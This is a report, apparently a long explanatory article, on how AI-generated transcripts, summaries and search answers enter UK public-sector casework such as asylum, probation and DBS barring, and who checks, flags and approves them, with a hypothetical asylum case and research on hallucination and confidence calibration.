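# Who Checks, Flags and Approves AI-Generated Source Material in Public-Sector Casework

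## How AI-generated material enters a case file

Casework is the handling of individual people's cases by a public body. Asylum officers, social workers, housing officers and benefits staff interview people, collect documents, look up the rules that apply, make decisions, and keep files that let a colleague or a court follow what they did. Much of this work is reading and writing, and public bodies have begun to use tools built on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, for parts of it.

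An AI tool may turn a recorded interview into a transcript, shorten the transcript to a summary, answer a question about policy or draft a letter. The result becomes AI-generated source material once a caseworker uses it as evidence or information in a case. The interview, recording, document or policy text behind it is the original source. The two can differ, and a caseworker who reads only the AI-generated version often cannot tell.

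### How widely public bodies use the tools

The Home Office, which decides UK asylum claims, has one AI tool that summarises interview transcripts and another that searches country policy. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by Open Rights Group, states that the department gave the search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and the summary tool to all caseworkers from April 2026. Open Rights Group is a campaign group that wants both tools suspended. Probation officers have had Justice Transcribe, which helps them record notes of their meetings with people on probation, since a full rollout in February and March 2026. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities* reports that the government expects it to save around 450,000 hours a year.

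Estimates of how many local authorities use AI transcription tools in social work differ. The charity CARE reported that a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, found the tools in use for social care at 85 authorities. Two months earlier, the supplier Beam had claimed on the website of the trade association techUK (2025) that its product Magic Notes alone was used by more than 100 authorities and 50,000 practitioners. A supplier has reason to count generously, and neither figure measures how often staff use the tools. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reported that 30% of 861 respondents used AI in their daily work in mid-2025, up from 21% of 713 in September 2024, though people who answer a trade magazine's poll are not a random sample.

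Evidence from elsewhere is patchier. *AI in local government* (2026), a University of Birmingham review of 101 council case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. Central government is building a transcription tool for council housing officers, with a first trial in daily work planned for late 2026, according to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026). Across the civil service, 27% of staff in the 2025 People Survey believed that AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. O'Sullivan's *Using it, not trusting it* (2026) describes a survey of 130 Scottish public sector staff who use AI routinely but rate their trust in it at 4.5 out of 10 on average. When the Department for Education opened its call for evidence,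 *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026), in March 2026, it said it had "limited information" on how councils use the technology.

### One claim, from interview to decision

Yusuf, an invented claimant, is a 34-year-old pharmacist who says that police in his country detained him twice for treating wounded protesters. At a short screening interview, an official notes his identity, his family and a brief account of why he is claiming asylum. Yusuf later fills in a questionnaire. The Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025) requires his caseworker, Daniel, to read all of this and the department's policy notes on Yusuf's country before holding the main interview.

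The interview takes place by video, through an interpreter. Daniel asks open questions, lets Yusuf explain anything that looks inconsistent, and keeps a written record. Yusuf has good reason to be thorough, because the government's *Claim asylum in the UK* tells applicants that anything they leave out can count against them. He gets copies of the record at the end and the audio afterwards. The transcript is 50 pages long, which is not unusual. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says caseworkers deal with transcripts of "50 pages or more".

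Eight weeks later a second caseworker, Ruth, takes over the file. She has never met Yusuf. She reads the transcript, looks up country policy, weighs whether his account is credible and writes a decision to grant or refuse protection. If she refuses, he can usually appeal.

AI can enter this route at four points. A transcription tool can turn the recording into text. A summary tool can reduce the 50 pages to a short document, as the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation does. A search tool can answer Ruth's question about how the authorities treat medical staff who helped protesters. The department's Asylum Policy Search, for example, is a chat interface that finds and summarises country notes. A drafting tool can write the first version of her decision letter.

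The Home Office's two tools cover the summary and the search. Social work offers clearer examples of the other steps. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes how dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record, transcribe and summarise an assessment into a standard template. If Yusuf's file passes through all four kinds of tool, the later ones work on what the earlier ones produced, so a word that the transcription tool gets wrong on page 31 can end up in a well-written sentence in the decision letter.

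Written records of asylum interviews were imperfect before AI was involved. According to the immigration law site EIN, auditors from UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, found problems with interpreting in half of the Home Office interviews they observed, including interpreters who summarised answers instead of translating them in full. The pilot study *Asylum interviews in the UK* reports that some applicants receive only the caseworker's notes, not a verbatim record. An AI-generated summary can therefore match the transcript exactly and still misstate what Yusuf said. The audio is the closest source to his original words, and using it requires someone who understands the language he spoke.

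### Four ways the material can be wrong

A *fabrication* is a statement that no original source supports. For example, Ruth's summary records that Yusuf marched in the protests, but he never said so. CARE reported a more serious, real case, in which a social worker told the Ada Lovelace researchers that a tool had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had not talked about suicide. Many people call such errors hallucinations, though AI researchers often use that word for any plausible falsehood a model produces.

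*Distortion of meaning* is harder to identify because the words do have a basis in the source. When asked about his second detention, Yusuf said he thought it was in October, but he had hardly slept in those weeks and his brother would know better. The summary leaves out his doubt and reads, "Police detained him again in October." In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Hopkins draws on 17 years in policing, investigations and safeguarding to warn that a summary that leaves out hesitation in this way can mislead even when it contains no false facts.

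AI summaries can also distort case notes systematically. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) describes an experiment in which Sam Rickman had language models write 30,000 summaries of real case notes on more than 600 people, varying only the person's gender. Meta's Llama 3 produced similar summaries for men and women. Google's Gemma described Mr Jones as "unable to access the community" but Mrs Jones, on the same facts, as "able to manage her daily activities". A council that allocated care based on such summaries would judge the man's needs to be greater.

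In an *omission*, the AI-generated material leaves out a fact from the original source that matters to the case. On page 38, Yusuf said that a hospital had set his broken wrist after the police released him. The summary doesn't mention this, and nothing in it could make Ruth suspicious.

The last kind is *wrong attribution or an outdated source*, where a real statement is attached to the wrong person or a real document no longer applies. Yusuf's brother belongs to an opposition party, but the summary attributes the membership to Yusuf. The search tool bases its answer on a country note that the department replaced last month.

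Some errors are obvious to any reader. Another interviewee in the Ada Lovelace study said their tool might write about "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child was talking about parents fighting. The line about the protests is harder to notice because it looks like every other line on the page.

### Why language models produce fluent errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces language models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from text which strings of words are likely. Models learn spelling and grammar very well because these follow patterns. Birthdays don't, so if a person's birthday appears in the training text once or never, the model can only produce a plausible date. The paper proves that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse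 valid statements with invalid ones. In its example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors are fluent because models learn the patterns of language well even when they get the facts wrong.

The second stage should correct this but often rewards it. Developers tune and rank models on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters also encourage guessing, since they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

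Ruth's summary tool has an advantage over a model asked for a birthday because it has the transcript to work from, but it can still make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues extend their analysis to models that search for and retrieve documents, and they show that a model can fail even when the question contains the answer. When asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned "2" or "3" in ten trials. They also asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and it gave the wrong one. According to Open Rights Group, both asylum tools run on GPT-4o, so advances in newer models won't help Yusuf until the Home Office changes the model.

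*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Public bodies would therefore have to manage and disclose errors rather than eliminate them. Because the proof covers all possible inputs, it does not estimate how often a tool will make errors on asylum transcripts, and finding that out requires testing the tool on transcripts.

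### The person in the loop, and the record afterwards

The Home Office's main reassurance is that a person makes the decision. An arrangement in which a person must review or decide before an AI output takes effect is usually called *human in the loop*. In the written answer *Asylum*, the minister Norris (2026) told Parliament that this principle makes it "not possible for decision makers to use the tool to decide an asylum claim". The department adds that caseworkers using policy search also need to open the full country note.

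This seems right as an account of who decides, but it doesn't answer the objection Alsherif and Deen (2026) raise in *AI in Asylum Decisions*. Both tools generate text that the caseworker reads before deciding, so they shape what she knows. The department's own pilots give this worry some basis, since specialists withdrew 9% of summaries before use as inaccurate or incomplete. Ruth may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not point out.

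Suppose she refuses the claim, partly because she sees no sign of injury. Her letter and the summary are now in the file for other people to use. At the appeal, Yusuf says the second detention was in November, having spoken to his brother. Because the summary gives October without qualification, his honest correction looks like a change of story, and caseworkers and judges weigh consistency when they assess credibility. Interviewers also tell claimants that the Home Office may pass information to other departments and organisations, so a council or health service may receive an account that omits his broken wrist.

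Hopkins argues that once staff have accepted a summary into a file, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of going back to the source. He compares this with the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent sub-postmasters, and with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by computer. Neither involved generative AI, but in both, people had to disprove an official account that they had not written and could not reconstruct. Yusuf is a little better placed, because he holds the interview record and the audio, which he could use to show that the summary is wrong. But Alsherif and Deen point out that applicants cannot see or correct the summary, and Open Rights Group found in October 2026 that the Home Office was still not telling claimants when it used AI on their cases. Yusuf therefore has no reason to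 suspect that the summary exists.

Casework well beyond asylum depends on the file in the same way. Joung, Nam and colleagues tried an AI note-taking tool with four social workers in South Korea. In their paper, *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, they stress that social work records help determine who is eligible for support and whose needs the welfare system recognises.

### Source check, uncertainty flag, approval

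Reviewing AI output involves at least three acts, and a person can do any of them without the others. Officials often speak of it as a single act.

A *source check* compares AI-generated material with its original source to see whether the material is supported, complete and applicable. Ruth does one when she searches the transcript for the protest march and doesn't find it. The reviewer is the person who checks the material before use, and may be the caseworker or someone else.

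An *uncertainty flag* is a mark, made by a tool or a person, that shows the next reader a statement is doubtful or unchecked. It does not resolve the doubt, but a flag reading "Month uncertain, see page 31" would have been enough to protect Yusuf at his appeal.

*Approval* is the recorded act by which a named person accepts material for use in a case. Ruth can approve the summary with one click whether she has checked it fully against its sources, glanced at the first page, or not looked at it. Unless the system requires more than a click, the entry in the file will be identical.

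### Responsibility, accountability and liability

When people ask who was responsible for something that went wrong, they may mean any of several things. *Responsibility* is the duty to carry out a task. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify how someone did it, and to face the consequences. *Legal liability* is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, such as a court order, damages or a professional sanction.

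In Yusuf's case these can fall on different people. Suppose the department told Ruth to check every statement in the summary against the transcript. She was responsible for that check and did it properly, except that she missed the protest march, which she must account for to her manager. She was not responsible for noticing that the summary left out the broken wrist, because nobody had asked her to look for omissions. Suppose also that other caseworkers had already reported missing injuries, and that the tool owner, the named official who answers for the tool's selection, testing and continued use, had kept it running unchanged. He then has to account for the omission, although he never opened Yusuf's file. The appeal is against the Home Office, and Ruth, the tool owner and the company that supplied the model are not parties to it.

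In other services, individual workers are more exposed. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors in AI-generated case notes. Hopkins argues that a supplier cannot carry a public duty, and that a frontline worker should not have to absorb a risk the organisation created by authorising the tool.

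## Checking AI-generated material against its sources

If a manager tells Ruth to "check the summary", she could reasonably do any of four things. She could confirm that the documents it refers to exist, check whether they support what the summary attributes to them, read the original source for facts the summary leaves out, or check whether the material is up to date and applies to Yusuf. A full source check includes all four, and they require different people and different access.

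### The steps of a source check

The easiest check is whether a cited source exists. When policy search refers Ruth to a country note, she opens the note to confirm that it exists. Software can do much of this for her by testing whether links work. This check matters most when a tool draws on many documents, because a language model can produce a convincing title for a note that nobody wrote. It matters less for an interview summary, which has only one source document that Ruth already has.

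To check a statement against the transcript, Ruth needs to find the relevant passage, which takes a minute if the summary gives a page number. If it doesn't, a false statement usually takes longer to check than a true one. She can confirm a true statement as soon as she finds the right passage, but to establish that Yusuf never spoke of marching in the protests, she has to read all 50 pages. Searching for "march" would miss "we walked with them to the square". Sometimes the transcript isn't enough. Daniel, who conducted the interview, may remember how unsure Yusuf was about October. If the doubt concerns the interpreting, someone who speaks Yusuf's language has to listen to the audio.

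To find omissions, Ruth has to read the whole transcript rather than start from the summary, and know enough asylum law to see why a hospital visit after a detention matters. Yusuf would notice the gap at once, but he can't see the summary.

Finally, a statement can match its source and still be useless for this case. The country note may be out of date, or it may describe how the authorities treat hospital doctors in the capital, whereas Yusuf ran a pharmacy in a small town. Ruth is the right person to judge whether the note applies to him because she knows his circumstances. But she is badly placed to know whether it is out of date, so that question is for the Home Office's country policy team. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) describes the policy search tool's answers as summaries of summaries, because country notes already condense other reports, and adds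 that the notes are slow to change. Opening the full note, as the Home Office requires, would reveal a misquotation but would not show whether the note is still current.

### Support rate and coverage

Two figures describe how well a piece of AI-generated material matches its source.

Support rate = supported statements ÷ all statements in the material

Coverage = material facts reported ÷ material facts in the file

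A material fact is one that could affect the decision. Suppose a file has 20 material facts and the summary makes 15 statements. The file supports 14 of the statements, and each of those 14 reports a different material fact. The support rate is 14 ÷ 15, or 93%. Coverage is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%.

Now suppose the summary has a citation for every statement and Ruth follows all 15. She finds the one statement that the file doesn't support and deletes it, which raises the support rate to 100%. She still finds none of the six omissions, because omitted material has no citation to follow, so coverage stays at 70%.

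Either figure can mislead on its own. A one-line summary recording that Yusuf is a pharmacist would have a support rate of 100% and coverage of 5%. Pasting in the entire transcript would score 100% on both but save no time.

Both measures also depend on judgement. If one of the 14 supported statements is "Police detained him again in October", which leaves out Yusuf's doubt, a strict reviewer would reject it, and the support rate would drop to 87% and coverage to 65%. Deciding which facts are material is harder, and two experienced caseworkers might list 18 and 23 of them. They would need to make their lists before reading the summary, so that it didn't influence what they looked for. Coverage also gives every fact the same weight, so omitting the broken wrist lowers it no more than omitting the date of a bus journey. A public body that used coverage would benefit from separately counting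 the facts that could decide a case on their own.

Coverage also takes more work to measure than support, because someone has to read the whole file rather than make 15 look-ups. The tool was supposed to shorten that reading, so a public body that measured coverage in every case would lose the time saving. It could instead measure coverage in a random sample of cases to learn how much its tool tends to leave out.

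### What citations, retrieval and grounding checks can miss

When a file is too large to give to a language model at once, developers usually add retrieval. The system cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. For each question, it finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives only those to the language model to answer from.

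In the Ministry of Justice's *Helping probation practitioners spend less time searching and more time supporting people* (2026), data scientists describe Delius, a case system to which probation staff add more than 40 million contact logs a year. Its old search matched exact words, so a search for "smoking" didn't find an entry where a colleague had written "cigarettes". Staff tried one related word after another until they felt sure they had missed nothing, which the team calls "search flurries". Since October 2025, a hybrid search has combined keywords with related meanings, so a search for "fire" is also more likely to find "arson" and "burn".

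This is an improvement, and an AI summary tool with better retrieval would also miss less. But the system still passes on only a limited number of passages. If it selects the eight closest to "mistreatment in detention" and Yusuf's account of the hospital ranks ninth, the language model never receives that account. A probation officer who gets few search results can see that and try another word, but Ruth gets a fluent paragraph, which gives her no reason to search again.

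Citations connect a statement to the passage or document behind it. They make it much easier to check whether the source supports the statement, but how much easier depends on how precise they are. If a citation points to a 60-page document, Ruth still has to do most of the searching. If the language model writes the citation itself, it can also get the citation wrong. Even when the citation is correct, the statement can be false. The line about Yusuf's party membership might cite a page where Yusuf says "he joined in 2019", and only someone who reads the lines above would learn that "he" is Yusuf's brother.

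In a grounding check, separate software automatically compares the language model's finished text with the retrieved passages and flags or blocks whatever they don't support. It should catch the claim about a protest march, because no passage mentions one. It is less reliable with the October date, because the passage does contain "October" and the software would have to treat the missing hesitation as a change of meaning.

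The bigger gap is that the grounding check compares the text only with what the system retrieved. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, explains that a summary could miss an entire page and still be faithful to the retrieved passages, pass every automated check and have working citation links. He is reasoning from the design of such a system and has no measurements of how often this happens. His reasoning is sound, and it also applies to outdated sources. If the system retrieves last month's country note, the check will confirm that the answer matches it, even if the note has since been replaced.

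Developers could have a second model list the material facts in the full file and compare them with the summary. This might find some omissions, but people would still have to read whole files to test how many facts the second model misses.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office piloted both of its asylum tools in 2024 and published an evaluation in April 2025. Each pilot compared caseworkers who had the tool with those who didn't. The department chose the units because they were available and did not try to make them representative.

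| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May to June and September to October 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Units taking part | 2 | 2 others |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 (43% of those asked) | 39 (78%) |
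| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

In the summary pilot, technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% of the summaries, and those cases went ahead without AI. Every result about time, confidence and decision quality therefore describes the tool's output after specialists had removed the worst of it. The 9% is a share of summaries, so it measures neither support rate nor coverage. A withdrawn summary would count once whether it had one small slip or left out half the claim, and the evaluation doesn't state how serious an error had to be for specialists to withdraw a summary.

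The summaries carried no references to the transcript. According to the Home Office, the designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and could reconsider. Some caseworkers reported that they saved little time as a result, presumably because they had to find the passages themselves. *Automating the Hostile Environment* says that policy search lacked references, but according to the evaluation, the summary tool lacked them. Users found that policy search gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries.

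Users liked the summaries more than they trusted them. Of the 26 users who answered the survey, 77% found that a summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure probably comes from the same survey, in which case it represents six people. The department discarded all six responses to the second round of the survey.

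Views on policy search were also mixed. Of its 39 respondents, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5% (about two people) were not. Just over half wanted to keep using it.

Caseworkers using the summary tool saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the time that those without it spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that reviews took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. That is plausible, but caseworkers also told the evaluators that a summary refreshed their memory and showed them what the claim was about, which may have helped them read the transcript faster or avoid reading it twice. The pilot data can't show which explanation is right, because caseworkers logged their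 own times and nobody recorded which pages they read. For policy search, caseworkers saved about 12 of the 37 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

Assessors in both pilots reviewed the quality of a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion. In the summary pilot, none of their reasons for faulting a decision involved the tool. This is mildly reassuring, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample sizes, and a small sample could easily miss a modest effect. The quality measure is also uncertain, because the assessors used Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports that inspectors used Calibre data to calculate the share of satisfactory decisions in the year to October 2025. They got 54%, the department got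 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the figures.

The evidence on over-reliance is the weakest part of the evaluation. The evaluators interviewed caseworkers and asked whether the summary had influenced their decisions, and all of them thought it had not. But caseworkers can't report missing a fact if they don't know the summary left it out. A better test would be to give caseworkers some summaries with known errors and count how many errors they find.

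The Home Office acknowledged most of these limits. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages and carrying out a larger evaluation afterwards.

### Who checks the asylum summaries now

Ministers' answers made it hard to tell when the summary tool came into use. In November 2025 Norris told Parliament that the Home Office planned a full rollout in the new year. He said it was also working on an assistant for writing asylum letters, which would add AI to the drafting step. On 20 April 2026 he said the summary tool was not yet in operation. On 28 April he gave two answers, reporting in one that the tool had become operational the day before and in the other that it had not.

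Later events support the 27 April date. Home Office specialists were sampling live summaries by the summer. In October a department spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use AI to help navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

An MP had asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers now that the pilot was over. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, that assessors regularly check interviews and decisions, and that the department was setting up ways to evaluate the tool and collect feedback. He did not name anyone who would read each summary before it was used. On this evidence, nobody has taken over the specialists' check of every summary. Instead, the department relies on the caseworker's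 own reading, checks of a small sample and an inbox for complaints.

The caseworker's reading is the strongest of these, if it happens. But Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify AI output against the original source. That is compatible with the minister's answer, because caseworkers can read both documents without comparing them. Ruth could follow the rule by reading the summary on Monday and the transcript on Tuesday, and never notice that the protest march appears in only one of them. She may also be short of time.

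The sample is the best available evidence about the live tool. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that specialists assessed 203 summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at first review. They examined 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, which is 15% of the original 203. If the 203 were a random sample, the true first-review failure rate would probably be between 17% and 28%.

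Both percentages are well above the pilot's 9%, and Open Rights Group presents them as a worse result, but the comparison is shaky because summaries could fail on different grounds in the pilot. According to Illingworth, specialists now score each summary on five criteria but fail it only if it doesn't help orient the caseworker or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. A poor score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, cannot fail it. In the pilot, specialists did withdraw summaries for missing information. So a summary that is accurate and helpful but omits Yusuf's broken wrist could have failed in 2024 and passed in 2026, while one that was merely unhelpful might have passed in 2024 and failed in 2026. The figures don't establish that the tool got worse, but they do show that a substantial share of live summaries failed the department's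 own test. That test is also lenient on omissions, which are the errors a caseworker is least able to see.

Open Rights Group also calculates that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases over four months. Since the tool went live at the end of April, three months would be a fairer period, and the share would then be nearer 0.4%. A small sample can still give a decent estimate of how often a tool fails, so the group goes too far when it claims that the summaries have no quality assurance. But sampling doesn't protect the people whose summaries go unchecked, whereas in the pilot the specialists checked everyone's.

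Caseworkers can report bad summaries to the inbox, and Illingworth found that it received seven reports in four months. If even one summary in ten was unfit for use, caseworkers would have seen thousands of bad ones and either rarely noticed or rarely reported them. The low number of reports is therefore not good evidence of quality.

The Home Office also checks a share of all asylum decisions, whether or not AI was used. Tuckett reports that it cut its target for these routine checks from 3.5% of decisions to 2%, although it added a 2% check of interviews. Assessors check whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but according to Illingworth they do not review the AI summary. If Ruth's letter repeats the October date, an assessor might find the mistake by checking the transcript but not learn that the summary introduced it, in which case the department would correct Ruth without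 fixing the tool.

In April 2026 Norris confirmed that the policy search tool had no standard operating procedure, though caseworkers received training, and that specialists were still testing it. According to EIN, his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped by August. The department logs the questions that caseworkers put to its tools, and Norris described those logs as auditable, but an auditor would also need the answers and the version of the country note that the tool used at the time.

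Staff opinion of the tools is lukewarm. Inspectors surveyed 252 asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and 138 gave a view on whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant. About half of those 138 agreed that they were, and 15% disagreed. The question covered every AI tool, and some caseworkers had used ones the Home Office does not allow. Tuckett found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, and managers told inspectors they had dealt with this. Sampling the output of approved tools will not detect such material.

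His inspectors also judged the effectiveness and reliability of policy search to be "varied". They gathered their evidence in 2025, before the summary tool went live, and no independent inspection of the tools has followed. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, and that the Home Office has committed to publishing updated evaluations. Both tools remain in use, although EIN reports a legal opinion that aspects of their use are probably unlawful.

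### The Disclosure and Barring Service's summaries

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Its barred lists hold almost 110,000 names. Employers and others send it referrals about people who may pose a risk, and a triage team reviews each case first. Since 2026 the team has had an AI summary of the evidence.

DBS published a record for its Barring Referral AI Summary Tool on the government's public register of algorithms in mid-October 2026, and Illingworth quotes the record at length. The Home Office has not done the same for its asylum tools. It says it began developing them before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively.

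The DBS tool reads the documents in a referral and produces a PDF of key information that cites the source document for each point. The PDF is added to the case when a caseworker first opens it. The tool uses Amazon's Titan Embedding to find relevant passages, an Nvidia model to caption images, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B to write the text. Automated checks then test whether the text follows from the retrieved evidence and whether it adds anything unsupported.

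If Ruth worked at DBS, she could trace the mention of the protest march to its supposed source in a few clicks, a clear advantage over the summaries in the Home Office pilot. This would make her more likely to find fabrications, distortions and wrong attributions, but it would not help her find a document that the tool never retrieved. Poor photograph captions are another risk, because they could introduce errors into the rest of the system even if the text matched the caption.

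DBS tested the tool in three stages, first on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of no more than 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. This order was sensible because it kept sensitive files out of the early tests. But Illingworth found no published accuracy figure, and even if the tool had handled all the real cases perfectly, a true failure rate of about 2% would still be plausible. The triage team receives around 1,200 cases a month, so a 2% failure rate would mean about 25 faulty summaries a month.

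The record lists five risks. One is that the summary may contain inaccuracies, omissions or unsupported conclusions. DBS responds to this with the citations, the automated checks, mandatory verification by a person and quality assurance of a sample. Another is that caseworkers may rely too heavily on the summaries. For this, DBS lists training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality assurance. Illingworth objects that all of this amounts to telling people to rely on the tool less. That is a little unfair, since managers and quality assurance staff can discover whether a caseworker has followed the instructions, but only if they check. About 16 caseworkers share the 1,200 cases, or three or four each per working day, and a manager who sees only the finished decisions won't know who read the evidence.

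Still, mandatory review of the source material is a stronger rule than anything Norris described for asylum summaries, because it ties the check to the AI tool. To find omissions, the caseworker also has to know what to look for. According to the DBS guide to referrals, staff at the first stage establish whether there is evidence that the person has engaged in "relevant conduct" or presents a risk of harm through their thoughts or beliefs, and whether the person works, has worked or might in future work in regulated activity. A reviewer could turn these criteria into a short list of questions and answer them from the documents before opening the summary.

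Suppose a school refers a teaching assistant, and a letter in the file says he also coaches swimming on Saturdays. If the summary presents an allegation as proven, he has a chance to correct it, because DBS must write to anyone it proposes to bar, disclose the information it relies on and give them eight weeks to respond. If the summary leaves out a second complaint from the swimming club, the case may close at triage without the children at the club having any way to know about the omission, and he would have no reason to object to it.

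## Marking uncertainty and passing it on

A source check doesn't always settle the matter. Ruth may find the passage about October, see that Yusuf was unsure, and have no way to establish the right month. She can still flag the uncertainty for the next reader. A flag can go in the tool's output, in the first reader's notes, or in whatever one team sends to another.

### Three places to mark doubt

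A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word as it writes, and software can record how close the alternatives were, which readers can't see in the text. For example, a transcription tool can record that it chose "fifteen" when "fifty" was almost as likely. Software can also repeat a request several times and compare the results for every sentence in every file. But these checks use only the material the software receives, so they can't detect that the interpreter shortened an answer. A low probability also doesn't indicate whether an error would matter. Yusuf could lose his appeal over a wrong month, but probably not over a wrong bus route.

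If Daniel reads the summary on the day of the interview, he will remember how long Yusuf hesitated before he said "October". Nobody later in the process has that memory, and Daniel will lose it within weeks. When Ruth is the first reader, she hasn't attended the interview, but she knows which statements she compared with the transcript and which she skipped.

The sender knows who will use the material next and what they won't have. Suppose Ruth's team passes the summary to a council that is assessing Yusuf's need for support. The council gets neither the transcript nor the audio, so it needs a caveat that seemed unnecessary when the transcript was in the same folder. But if Daniel wrote nothing about the hesitation, Ruth's team has no caveat to pass on.

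### How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the statements it gives 80% confidence are right. Calibration is different from accuracy. A tool that got 60% of dates right would still be well calibrated if it reported 60% confidence in each date, and Ruth would know to check them all.

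Language models tend to overstate their confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, logic and reading questions, among others. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They also guessed people's age at death from their sex and current age, and stated the chance that each guess was within a given number of years. For guesses within one year, they stated 34% when the true chance was about 10%. For guesses within 20 years, they were too cautious, stating 81% when the true chance was 92%. Stated confidence was most inflated on the hardest questions, where a reviewer most needs a warning.

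The best newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 30% confidence scores 0.09. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average.

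Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models, did worst at 0.367, so a public body can't assume that an upgrade will make its tool's confidence more reliable.

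Part of the problem is how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence follows a separate, almost unconnected signal. Steering stated confidence towards the well-calibrated signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components and improved calibration by intervening on them. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which commercial suppliers often don't give customers.

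A council that ran a small model on its own computers would have that access, but the model's stated confidence might be less reliable to begin with. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Confident wording can mislead just as a confident number can. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, with the other languages in between. Yusuf's transcript is in English, but a tool reading letters from his home country might be overconfident more often.

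Most of these tests had one right answer per question, but an interview can be summarised correctly in many ways. A model might divide its probability between "Police held him for two days" and "He spent two days in custody", which gives each sentence a low score although both are correct. In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) developed scores that allow for this and improved calibration on summaries, but they used two models that are older and much smaller than those in the asylum tools. The Home Office therefore can't use the figures from multiple-choice tests to judge how far to trust a confidence score on an interview summary.

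### Sending uncertain outputs to a reviewer

Outputs that score below a confidence threshold go to a reviewer, and the rest go straight into use. Raising the threshold sends more outputs to reviewers and should let fewer errors through.

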